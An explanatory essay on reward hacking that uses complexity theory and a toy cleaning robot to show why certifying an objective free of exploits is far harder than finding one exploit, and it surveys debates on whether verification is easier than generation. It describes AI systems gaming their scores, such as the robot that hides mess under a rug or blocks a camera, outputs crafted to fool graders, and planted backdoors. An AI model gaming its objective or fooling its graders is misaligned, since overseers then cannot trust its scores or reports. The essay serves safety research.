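# Proving that an objective has no exploit versus recognizing one exploit

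## What does it mean to say that an objective has no exploit?

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the score that designers build a system to maximize, such as the points in a video game or the marks that a second model gives to the system's answers. The score stands in for what the designers want, called the intended goal, which is harder to measure. People who train a program to play a racing game want it to race well, and they use points because a computer can count them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes objectives as an attempt to capture the designer's informal intent, and warns that a system can satisfy an objective as literally written without fulfilling that intent.

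An exploit is a way of acting that scores well on the objective but badly on the intended goal. Researchers have found many. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups and ignored the course, and a robot that received undeserved reward from its reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it had to grasp. The technical literature calls this behavior reward hacking and often calls the objective a proxy.

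People noticed these exploits because a system had already used them. It is harder to tell whether an objective has exploits that nobody has seen yet. One example is enough to show that an exploit exists, but showing that there are none requires accounting for everything the system could do. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation problems require, makes this difference precise. The difference matters to anyone who has to vouch for an objective before a system starts to maximize it.

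### A robot and a camera

Suppose a company builds a robot to keep an office clean. Every evening a camera photographs the floor, and a program uses the photograph to score the robot for the day. The grader is whatever assigns the score, whether a program, a model or a person. Here it is the camera and the program together. The example is adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might close its eyes.

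Each day the robot idles, cleans, or hides the mess under the rug. Idling scores 0 and is worth 0 to the people in the office. Cleaning scores 8 and is worth 8. Hiding the mess scores 10 because the floor looks better than it would after cleaning, but the mess rots, so the day is worth −5. The last column of the table gives the scores after a repair to the camera.

| Behaviour | Score | Real value | Score after the repair |
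|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Hide the mess | 10 | −5 | 6 |

A strategy, which most papers call a "policy", is a complete way of acting that is available to the system. In each strategy for this robot, it cleans on a share *c* of the days, hides the mess on a share *h*, and idles on the rest. The strategy's average daily score is 8*c* + 10*h*, and its average real value is 8*c* − 5*h*.

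"Well" and "badly" need thresholds before anyone can check them. Here, a strategy scores well if it averages at least 8, as a robot that cleans every day does. It does badly if its real value is below 0, meaning the office would be better off with the robot switched off. Hiding the mess every day is then an exploit. It is also the highest-scoring strategy, so a robot that maximizes its score well enough will end up hiding the mess every day.

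Hiding the mess on seven days in ten and cleaning on the other three is also an exploit, with an average score of 9.4 and an average real value of −1.1. Every mix of cleaning and hiding is an exploit if hiding takes up more than eight days in thirteen, so there are infinitely many. But finding one, working out its score and real value, and comparing them with the thresholds is enough to prove that the objective has an exploit. An example that proves a claim in this way is called a witness.

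The designers now repair the camera's program so that it detects the bulge in the rug, and hiding the mess scores 6. Hiding every day is no longer an exploit, because 6 falls short of 8. But that clears one strategy out of infinitely many. Perhaps some mix of hiding and cleaning still averages 8 and does harm? None does, and one line proves it:

8*c* + 6*h* ≤ 8(*c* + *h*) ≤ 8

The average reaches 8 only when *h* is 0 and *c* is 1, which means that the robot cleans every day, and the real value is then 8 as well. This line is a certificate: a proof about every strategy that a reader can check without going through the strategies again. (Textbooks often use "witness" and "certificate" interchangeably. Keeping them apart saves a good deal of confusion.)

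The certificate holds only for these thresholds and these three behaviours. A real robot could do a fourth thing, such as sweeping the dirt behind a cupboard. Skalse and colleagues also apply a stricter test, under which an objective fails if it ranks any two strategies in the opposite order to the intended goal. The repaired camera fails that test because hiding still scores higher than idling.

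### "There is" and "for every"

Write *S*(π) for the average score of a strategy π and *V*(π) for its average real value. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The two claims about the robot's objective are then:

An exploit exists: ∃π such that *S*(π) ≥ 8 and *V*(π) < 0.

No exploit exists: ∀π, *S*(π) < 8 or *V*(π) ≥ 0.

Each claim is the negation of the other, so for any objective exactly one of them is true. If no strategy combines a high score with a negative value, then every strategy lacks at least one of the two, which is why the lower line uses "or". Logicians call a claim with ∃ existential and a claim with ∀ universal.

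The two claims need very different evidence, though. Hiding the mess was enough to prove the existential claim before the repair, but no single strategy can prove the universal claim after it. Daily cleaning scores 8 and does good, but that is no evidence about strategies that hide the mess under the rug.

The universal claim was easy to prove with three behaviours, but most systems face far more choices. A robot that makes 300 yes-or-no choices in a day (enter this room or not, move this chair or not) has 2³⁰⁰ strategies, which is more than 10⁹⁰. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that a binary numeral of only 60 digits denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds, so an inspector who had tried one strategy per second since the Big Bang would not yet have finished checking a robot with 60 choices. The figure of 2³⁰⁰ also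 assumes that the robot fixes all its choices in advance. If later choices may depend on what it finds along the way, there are vastly more strategies.

Nobody will ever check 10⁹⁰ cases one by one, so a claim about all of them needs an argument that covers them together, as the line of algebra did for the repaired camera. Mathematicians find such arguments all the time, sometimes after a very long wait. According to the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved in 2026, the infinitely many nontrivial zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line. Finding one zero off the line would have refuted the hypothesis, but it could not have been proved by checking zeros individually, however many turned out to be on the line.

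### Short proofs of "yes" and short proofs of "no"

To judge how often we can count on a short argument like this, complexity theorists ask how the work grows with the length of the problem. They call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays within some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. For an input of length 300, the cube is 27 million steps, which a computer can easily do, whereas an algorithm whose work doubles with each added symbol needs 2³⁰⁰ steps.

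Their standard puzzle is satisfiability. It starts from a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the task is to determine whether some assignment of values makes the whole formula true. Here is a small one:

(*x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*) and (not *x* or *y*)

Setting *x* and *y* to true satisfies the formula, and that assignment is the entire proof, which a reader can check at a glance. For a formula with a thousand variables, the proof would be a list of a thousand values, still short and quick to check, however long it took to find.

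If we add a fourth part, (not *x* or not *y*), no assignment works. One way to prove this is to list all four assignments and the part each one violates, but with *n* variables this table has 2ⁿ rows. A shorter proof needs only two cases. If *x* is true, the last two parts require *y* to be both true and false, and if *x* is false, the first two parts do the same. Many formulas have shortcuts like this, but no known method of proof gives every unsatisfiable formula a short proof, meaning one of polynomial length.

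NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is "Is this formula satisfiable?" coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have such witnesses. It includes "Is this formula unsatisfiable?", since a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's equivalent definitions, NP problems have the form "there is a short string such that …" and coNP problems have the form "for every short string, …". Whether the two classes differ is an open question, but most theorists believe they do. If so, every method of proof leaves some unsatisfiable formulas without a short proof.

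Deciding whether an objective has an exploit has the form of an NP problem if strategies have short descriptions and we can quickly compute both the score and the real value of any strategy. The second condition is a large assumption outside toy examples. Under the same conditions, deciding whether an objective is free of exploits has the form of a coNP problem, and for some families of objectives it is as hard as any problem in coNP.

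Proving that no combination works doesn't require trying every one. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of the puzzle in which each part of the formula contains three variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that its running time is about 2 raised to a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), multiplied by a polynomial. That grows more slowly than 2 raised to any fixed fraction of *n*, which refutes a hypothesis that much of the field had relied on since 1999, but it still grows faster than every polynomial. A log of the algorithm's run on an unsatisfiable formula would be a kind of proof. For large enough formulas it would be far shorter than the full table, but its length would not be guaranteed to stay within a polynomial bound.

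Proving a universal claim can take a great deal of computation, even when checking a single example is easy. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route that was 855,597 units long on a mathematical map, and anyone with the data could confirm its length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter route existed took another fourteen months. By June 2003, researchers had proved that every route measures at least 855,528 units, so a better one could save at most 69 units. On 20 May 2004, their lower bound reached the length of Helsgaun's route. The computation would have taken a single machine about 85 years, even though it did not check every route, because there are far too many. The June 2003 bound was already useful as a partial certificate, since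 it left little room for a better route, though it did not yet exclude one.

P versus NP, the central problem of complexity theory, has the same asymmetry. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and the question is whether it contains everything in NP. One efficient algorithm for satisfiability, with a proof that it works, would show that it does. To show that it does not, Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), one has to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof. A reader replied that people could once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, where a proof must rule out all possible arrangements, yet one was eventually found. A universal claim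 can be provable even if it covers a vast number of cases, but that number is a good reason not to count on having a proof when someone needs it.

You can refute the claim that an objective is safe by producing one exploit and checking it. Certifying the claim requires ruling out every strategy open to the system, and when there are too many strategies to list, that takes a proof that covers them together. No known general method guarantees that such a proof will be short, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists. We can therefore rely on an answer being easier to check than to find only when the answer is an exploit.

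### Why ask before deployment?

Once a system is deployed, we can observe its strategy, and it takes only one check to determine whether that strategy is an exploit. Nobody knows before deployment which strategy the system will settle on, so a claim that the objective has no exploit must cover every possible strategy.

One could try to avoid it by training the system in a laboratory, predicting its later behaviour from what it does there, and judging that behaviour. This can go wrong if, for example, the cleaning robot learns to clean early and discovers the rug late. As long as it only idles and cleans, its score and its real value are equal, and both climb towards 8. Nobody watching it in those weeks could tell the faulty camera from a sound one. When it finds the rug, its score rises to 10 and its real value drops to −5.

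This has happened in real training runs. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which score and real value rose together at first, then real value suddenly collapsed while the score kept climbing. Better optimization can also produce entirely new behaviour. They cite a simulated running creature, the Half-Cheetah, that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. A designer therefore cannot assume that the system will find the best-scoring strategy, or that it will keep using the one it showed in the laboratory.

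Exploits are harder still to predict in more capable systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that the probability of a workable exploit increases greatly with the complexity of the agent and its available strategies. With the relatively simple systems of 2016, designers could often wait to fix an exploit until after it appeared. An advertising system with a broken feedback loop, for example, lost some revenue until someone replaced it. Amodei and colleagues expected the problem to become more severe with agents that act over longer periods, partly because an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no reason to give it up.

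A definition that considers every strategy can rule out an objective because of an exploit that no system would ever find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative in this way. They leave for later work the question of when an objective with exploits is still safe, for instance with high probability or under limited optimization. They justify their caution by arguing that researchers understand too little about how training methods search through strategies to say which exploits won't be found.

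## Is checking an objective harder than writing one?

To rule out exploits before deployment, somebody has to check the finished objective. According to a popular rule of thumb in AI, "verification is easier than generation", meaning that checking an answer takes less work than coming up with one. Several plans for supervising advanced AI rely on this rule. If it held for objectives, a company could leave the writing to whoever was quickest, or to a machine, and focus on checking the result carefully.

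### The case for the slogan

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, Jan Leike has made the best-known case for the slogan. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, imagines a language model that writes an entire code base. People are poor at finding bugs, so a reviewer working alone will miss some. If a second model identifies a line and an input on which that line fails, the reviewer only has to check that line with that input, which is far less work than finding the bug.

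Leike's written version, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), gives evidence from other fields. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would make the slogan formally true for a large class of problems. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. The essay also gives figures for academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But if each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of them, and real committees can also agree because they missed the same error.

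Newer measurements also suggest that checking is easier than solving. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark built on advanced mathematics, three models checked the steps of their own solutions. All three generally judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had solved correctly. The comparison somewhat favors checking, because random guessing gets about half the judgments right but almost none of the solution steps. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that researchers use "generation-verification gap" for several distinct phenomena, including the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list, which has little to do with P and NP.

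The reviewer in Leike's example confirms that a bug exists, which doesn't show whether the code has others. Leike grants in the talk that an assistant may report real bugs without finding all of them. He says evaluating the whole code base is still easier than writing it if the assistant is perfect at finding bugs, but nobody can confirm that the assistant is perfect by looking at one line of code.

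Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* applies the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. According to Wei's "verifier's law", AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, because a quick and reliable check on answers supplies the score used in training. Sudoku is easy to verify, but Wei doesn't claim that every task is. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet that anyone could propose, such as bison and broccoli, would take years to test.

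Wei's law concerns how easily a grader can check answers, and the grader's check serves as the objective. Someone who vouches for the objective therefore has to check the grader. For sudoku, checking the grader hardly differs from checking an answer, because the rules state exactly what a solver wants. The two tasks differ more in another of Wei's examples, a coding problem with a set of test cases. The tests check any one program in moments, but a program can pass them all and still fail on inputs they leave out. Wei asks for tests with "ample coverage", and whether the coverage is ample depends on every program that might pass.

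*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) includes this demand in its definition of a verifier. Besides tracking the truth and needing few resources to run, a verifier must be robust under optimization, meaning that a system trained to fool it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. This is close to requiring that it have no exploit. The paper finds such verifiers only in formal domains, such as proof checking, program execution and the rules of games.

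A grader that falls short of this can still be useful. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can turn it into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, though an approximate checker only raises the expected quality of the result. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulated a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Picking the candidate it scored highest out of 4,096 achieved 50.2% of the gain that a perfect verifier would have. But the verifier's errors were noise, and the candidates had not learned to exploit them, as a system in training can.

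### Programs that halt

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the slogan that verification is easier than generation. Wentworth argues that people take the slogan from P versus NP, but NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The theory therefore supports only the narrower claim that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim".

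Outside NP, checking can be harder than writing. Wentworth's example is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. The claim that a program *never* halts is closer to the claim that an objective has no exploit, because it covers every future step, much as "no exploit" covers every strategy. Writing a program that never halts is also trivial, since an endless loop will do. If a program does halt, running it for long enough will show this, but no amount of running proves that it never will.

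Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, replied under the post that this proves less than it seems to. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, anyone can do it by making a twelve-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and philosophical work on what "tall" means, but the judge can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. They can reject it and ask for a clearer one without having to settle whether arithmetic is consistent.

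Christiano also pointed out that the slogan is only that checking is *easier* than generating, so an example in which checking is hard doesn't refute it. Wentworth had written that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either.

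In 2024, Wentworth wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that most household goods have flaws their buyers fail to notice. One commenter replied that a refrigerator's hidden flaws count against the claim that checking is easier than building only if building a better refrigerator is easier than noticing them. But checking can be easier than building and still be too hard for someone who needs to know that a system is safe. Wentworth argues in the comments that a single property is enough to block people from outsourcing alignment, if their survival depends on it and they find it hard to verify. Freedom from exploits could be such a property.

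Wentworth's strongest point against sending things back, made in the comments on the 2022 post, is that checking becomes hard when the checker has to work for every possible input, especially when an adversary chooses the input. An adversary would heap a little sand over a bucket rather than hand over a pile of 6.0000001 inches, and the judge would see what looks like a good, tall pile and have no reason to send it back.

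Adversarial inputs can arise without a human adversary. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier proposal of Leike's, warns that optimizing research to look promising to a reviewer also favours research that fools the reviewer. A system that maximizes an objective puts the same pressure on its grader. Leike's essay accepts that adversarial inputs may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. Its example is a backdoor that someone plants in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, which a reviewer who doesn't know the technique will miss in the code.

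Another commenter under Wentworth's post described the difficulty using complexity classes. Checking that a plan contains no hidden, world-ending message is "more co-NPish than NP-ish", because even when there is no such message, seeing the plan doesn't make that easy to verify. The commenter thought that checking whether some actions are the first half of a strategy to take over the world might be closer to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems can require looking ahead through many rounds of moves and replies, as in a board game.

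### A ladder of complexity classes

Three years earlier, Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, had sorted such tasks in a comment on Paul Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019). Christiano's post imagines a magic box called Opt. Given any program that assigns a number to each string of *n* bits, the box returns the string with the highest number, using only *n* times the computation of running the program once. Trying every string would take 2ⁿ times the computation of a single run. Dai listed several tasks in AI safety with the class each seemed to belong to, and later compared them with the work of cryptographers. The table applies the list to objectives.

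| Task | Form of the claim | Class | How cryptographers handle the same task for a cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm an exploit | This strategy is an exploit | P | They run the attack |
| Find an exploit | There is a strategy that is an exploit | NP | Individual researchers find flaws |
| Certify an objective | For every strategy, it is not an exploit | coNP | Many people try to break the cipher and fail |
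| Design a safe objective | There is an objective such that, for every strategy, it is not an exploit | Σ₂P | The whole field takes part in a contest |
| Show that no safe objective exists | For every objective, there is a strategy that is an exploit | Π₂P | They leave it unsolved |

These are analogies. Dai drew on an earlier idea of human counterparts to the classes, in which a person's judgment takes the place of the quick check at the lowest level. The classes apply literally to objectives only if the score and the real value are both quick to compute.

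Σ₂P (read "sigma two P") contains the yes-or-no problems of the form "there is a short *x* such that, for every short *y*, a quick check succeeds". In a design problem, *x* is the objective and *y* is a strategy. A designer who has found a safe objective can show it to an inspector, but the inspector still can't quickly confirm that it is safe, because the check must succeed for every strategy. In an NP problem, the inspector needs only *x* to run the quick check.

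The cleaning robot gives a small example. Suppose its designers can choose a penalty *p* for a bulge in the rug, so that hiding the mess scores 10 − *p*. They need a penalty that works against every mix of cleaning on a share *c* of the days and hiding on a share *h*:

∃*p* ∀(*c*, *h*): 8*c* + (10 − *p*)*h* < 8 or 8*c* − 5*h* ≥ 0

A penalty of 1 fails, because hiding every day scores 9 and is worth −5. A penalty of 4 lowers the score for hiding to 6, as the repair to the camera did, and the same algebra covers every mix. Any penalty above 2 works. If the camera were so dim that the penalty could never exceed 2, no setting would be safe, because hiding every day would always score at least 8. The claim that no setting is safe has the Π₂P form, and it is easy to prove here only because one strategy defeats every setting. Usually each objective has its own exploits, and a proof that no objective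 is safe has to deal with them all.

Opt could easily certify that an objective has no exploit. Someone could have it search for the strategy that comes closest to being an exploit, and if even that one is harmless, the objective has none. Designing an objective with Opt is harder, because to compare objectives by their worst exploits, the program given to Opt would have to use Opt itself, which the rules don't allow. A commenter called Buck made this point about policies, describing Opt as "an NP oracle, not a Σ2P oracle". Buck added that people could still test designs one at a time and refuse to run any that failed, so that at worst the system does nothing.

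An efficient algorithm for every problem in NP would remove the difference in difficulty between the levels of the hierarchy. It would answer the "for every strategy" part quickly. The design problem would then have the form of an NP problem, so the algorithm would solve that too. Nobody knows of such an algorithm. Christiano also cautioned that a problem at a higher level isn't always harder in practice. Both NP and Σ₂P contain problems that nobody can solve, so in either case people rely on special structure in the particular problem.

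### Certifying against refuting

The dispute over the slogan mixes up three comparisons. One is between certifying an objective and refuting it. Certifying is harder, because a single exploit is enough to refute the objective, as long as people can recognize the harm when they see it.

In comments under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Christiano wrote that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but in practice quite easy to verify a correct claim that it does. A defender has to check all of the code, while an attacker can concentrate on hiding a flaw in one place. Christiano found the ease of verification encouraging because people can have AI systems help with the search. Another commenter asked when, after repeated rounds of an AI reporting a problem and people fixing it, anyone could trust a report that no problems remain.

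Wentworth and Christiano can both be right. As another commenter suggested, doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and finding a noteworthy example is harder than verifying that it is noteworthy.

This doesn't mean that an algorithm needs longer to answer "no exploit" than to answer "exploit". A program that always settles the question can give either answer. The difference appears when the search is incomplete, as it must be when a robot has 2³⁰⁰ strategies and there is no shortcut for checking them. An attacker who finds an exploit on the thousandth try has proved that one exists, while an attacker who fails a thousand times has ruled out only the strategies tried.

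### Certifying against designing

Some things are harder to check than to make, but this doesn't establish that an objective is harder to check than to write. A commenter under Wentworth's post gave the example of a semiprime, a number that is the product of two primes. Multiplying 89 by 97 gives 8,633, but someone who sees only 8,633 has to factor it to find out that it is a semiprime, and for numbers with hundreds of digits, factoring takes vastly more work than multiplying. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* acknowledges that it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog and very hard to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Leike also allows that if AI-written code might contain a trap and nobody dares to run it, writing the code from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

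Objectives can behave in the same way. A grader that awards 0 every day has no exploits, because no strategy scores well, though it is no use to anyone. More generally, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains, generating a correct answer gets easier as the share of correct answers grows. If one objective in ten were safe, a designer who drew objectives at random would hit on a safe one after ten draws on average. But the designer wouldn't know which one it was. (Many correct answers don't always make checking hard. The paper's example is odd numbers, which anyone can recognize from the last digit.)

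Designers usually have to meet a specification, such as "cleaning every day scores at least 8", and know that they have met it. In the worst case, this is at least as hard as certifying an objective. A method that could always determine whether a list of candidate objectives contains a safe one could also certify or refute a single objective, given a list containing only that objective. Every certifying problem is therefore a designing problem with only one candidate, which is why Σ₂P contains all of coNP.

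A designer can often avoid the worst cases. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* observed that someone generating a thing can stick to what they understand well, while someone verifying things has to deal with whatever they are given. Similarly, if asked for a program that halts, Christiano would write one that obviously halts, and would send back anyone else's program that didn't obviously halt.

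Dai's list includes this approach. Requiring a safe design to come with a clear argument for its safety reduces the problem of whether one exists from Σ₂P to NP, because the design and the argument together form a witness that people can check. But this requirement rejects safe designs that lack such an argument along with the dangerous ones. Dai worried that failing to find a design with a clear argument would leave people unsure whether any safe design exists. Christiano was content with the narrower aim, and thought it harder to determine whether aligned AI is impossible than whether there is any hope for AI that people can know to be aligned.

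Whether checking an objective is harder than writing one therefore depends on what the inspector may refuse. An inspector who has to judge every objective, with no explanation from the writer, can easily have the harder job. If the inspector may refuse any objective that lacks a clear argument, the writer has to do much of the work.

### Checking a proof against finding one

Once someone supplies a clear argument, the slogan holds in its ordinary sense. The algebra for the repaired camera took some thought to find but takes seconds to check. A commenter under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* explained why, in principle, checking never has to take more work than finding. Suppose an algorithm always finds a proof when there is one. A checker can then ignore any proof it receives, run the algorithm itself, and accept if the algorithm succeeds. The interesting cases are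 those where checking takes far less work than finding, and such cases exist if P and NP differ. Another commenter thought Wentworth's halting example went wrong because verifying, in this context, means checking a proof, and whoever wrote the program had not supplied one.

*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes a similar comparison for software. It distinguishes an analyser, which has to discover true statements about a program's behaviour, from a verifier, which only has to check statements it is given. Rice's theorem rules out any algorithm that decides a nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. The paper proves a version of this theorem for analysers and verifiers, and makes precise the common belief that analysis is harder.

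A proof still depends on its premises, and checking those can be harder than checking the steps. In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth imagines an AI that hands over a purported proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for the buyer's long-term values. The buyer can't tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about those values. Wentworth adds that software has the same problem, because stating what one wants in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code. Another commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense, since nobody can describe even a very slow computation that would solve it. The cleaning robot avoids this difficulty only because it is a toy example. Anyone can check the algebra once somebody has decided that a day of mess rotting under the rug is worth −5.

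## Can a useful objective be free of exploits at all?

Nobody can prove that an objective has no exploit unless it has none. The repaired camera has no exploit under the thresholds chosen for it, but it fails Skalse and colleagues' stricter test, which has no thresholds. They found that hardly any useful objective can pass that test.

Their definition compares strategies in pairs. An objective is hackable if some change of strategy raises the score and lowers the real value:

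∃π, π′ such that *S*(π′) > *S*(π) and *V*(π′) < *V*(π)

We call such a pair a reversal. The repaired camera has one, because switching from idling to hiding the mess raises the score from 0 to 6 but lowers the real value from 0 to −5.

If an objective had no reversals, its score could never rise while the real value fell, whatever route training took. Two kinds of objective meet this condition in uninteresting ways. A trivial objective gives every strategy the same score, so it can't guide a system. An equivalent objective ranks all strategies exactly as the intended goal does, but designers use proxies because they can't write such an objective down. They would like an objective between these two, simpler than the intended goal but never in conflict with it.

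### Three rooms and a coin

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the designers award one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, it has eight strategies, and no two of them form a reversal, because the unrewarded kitchen is worth too little to outweigh a point gained elsewhere. If the designers reward only the attic, there is a reversal, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

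Whether an objective can safely ignore differences between rooms also depends on the rooms' values. Giving each room one point works if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two together.

The objective that rewards the attic and the bedroom has no reversals among the eight fixed strategies, but it has one if the robot can randomize by tossing a coin. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 and is worth 1. Cleaning only the attic, and only when the coin lands heads, scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 on average, so it scores higher than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less.

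Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of strategies is rich enough, every objective without reversals is either trivial or equivalent to the intended goal. "Rich enough" means that the set contains at least one strategy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any combination, without taking it out of the set. The set of all randomized strategies meets this condition. So does the set of strategies that score within some small margin of the best, so ignoring low scorers doesn't avoid the result. Ignoring very random strategies doesn't avoid it either. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, but nothing else about how the environment works.

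### Why there is nothing in between

A strategy's average score depends only on how often it takes each action in each situation. For the office robot, these frequencies are *c*, the share of days it spends cleaning, and *h*, the share it spends hiding the mess. With the repaired camera, the score is 8*c* + 6*h* and the real value is 8*c* − 5*h*. Both are linear, so moving a day from idling to hiding always raises the score by one fixed amount and lowers the real value by another.

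The strategies can be drawn as points in a triangle whose corners are idling, cleaning and hiding every day. Strategies with the same score lie on a straight line, and so do strategies with the same real value. One line of each kind passes through any point inside the triangle. The two lines divide the area around the point into four wedges, and in one of these the score is higher and the real value lower. A small step into that wedge makes a reversal. For example, a robot that cleans on 40% of days, hides on 20% and idles on the rest has a score of 4.4 and a real value of 2.2. If it hides on another 10% of days instead of idling, its score rises to 5.0 and its real value falls to 1.7.

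The wedge disappears only if the two lines coincide. The score and the real value then either rise together, which makes the objective equivalent, or move in opposite directions, so every gain in score is a loss in real value. Because both are linear, whatever holds near one point holds across the whole triangle. The same argument applies in larger environments, where the triangle becomes a solid with many dimensions. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe this solid in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* as a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, whose corners are strategies that never randomize.

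In the robot example, only a penalty of exactly 15 for the bulge in the rug rules out exploits, because cleaning scores 8 and is worth 8, so hiding has to score −5. If the penalty is 14, a robot that hides on 64% of days and cleans on the rest scores 0.32 but is worth −0.32, so it beats idling on score while doing slight harm. If the penalty is 16, a robot that hides on 60% of days and cleans on the rest scores −0.4 but is worth 0.2, so switching to idling would raise the score and lower the real value. By contrast, any penalty above 2 was enough to rule out exploits under the definition with thresholds.

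*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economics. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. The 2026 paper applies this result to AI systems evaluated on fewer dimensions of quality than the intended goal has. It argues that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools, because tool combinations multiply faster than designers can add checks. This is a stronger kind of claim than the theorem on reversals because it concerns what an optimizing system *will* do, and it depends on the assumed growth rates.

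### When the strategies are finite in number

Randomizing spoiled the objective for the three-room house, so one might try to forbid it. Skalse and colleagues also gave a proof that for any finite set of strategies that differ in their behaviour, there is an objective without reversals that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the intended goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem needs another condition, because it fails when there are only two strategies and the intended goal prefers one of them. An objective that prefers the same strategy is equivalent, one that prefers the other is hackable, and one that scores them equally is trivial.

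The same thing happens with more strategies if their frequencies all lie on a single line, as they do for a robot that can only hide the mess every day, on half the days or never. The corrected theorem excludes these cases. The 2026 paper rightly calls the correction minor. If the only strategies are idling, cleaning and hiding, a camera that gives 8 for cleaning and 0 for the other two has no reversals. It doesn't distinguish a hidden mess from an idle day, but it never ranks hiding above idling.

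The theorem covers even the robot with 2³⁰⁰ strategies, as long as it never randomizes. But it guarantees only that such an objective exists. The proof constructs one by starting from the intended goal and altering it gradually until two strategies first tie, so it doesn't help designers who can't write the intended goal down. The result can also fail if the robot may randomize. For example, the robot with the three-strategy camera could clean one day in ten and hide the mess on the other nine. It would then score 0.8, more than an idle robot, but be worth −3.7.

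### A perfect score in a faulty simulator

Even if the designers wrote a perfect score, with the right deduction for mess that rots under a rug, the robot could still choose badly if it planned in a simulator where nothing rots. A simulator that predicts the results of each action is called a world model, and many systems learn theirs from data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of strategies in the opposite order to reality.

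The earlier proof doesn't work for world models, because a strategy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of what happens next. The straight lines in the triangle become curves. Instead, at each strategy that gives every action a nonzero probability, the paper compares the directions in which the simulated value and the true value rise fastest. Unless those directions coincide, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. If they coincide throughout even a small region, they coincide everywhere, because both values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities. So on rich sets of strategies, every world model without reversals is either trivial or equivalent to reality. The same argument gives a second proof of the theorem about objectives.

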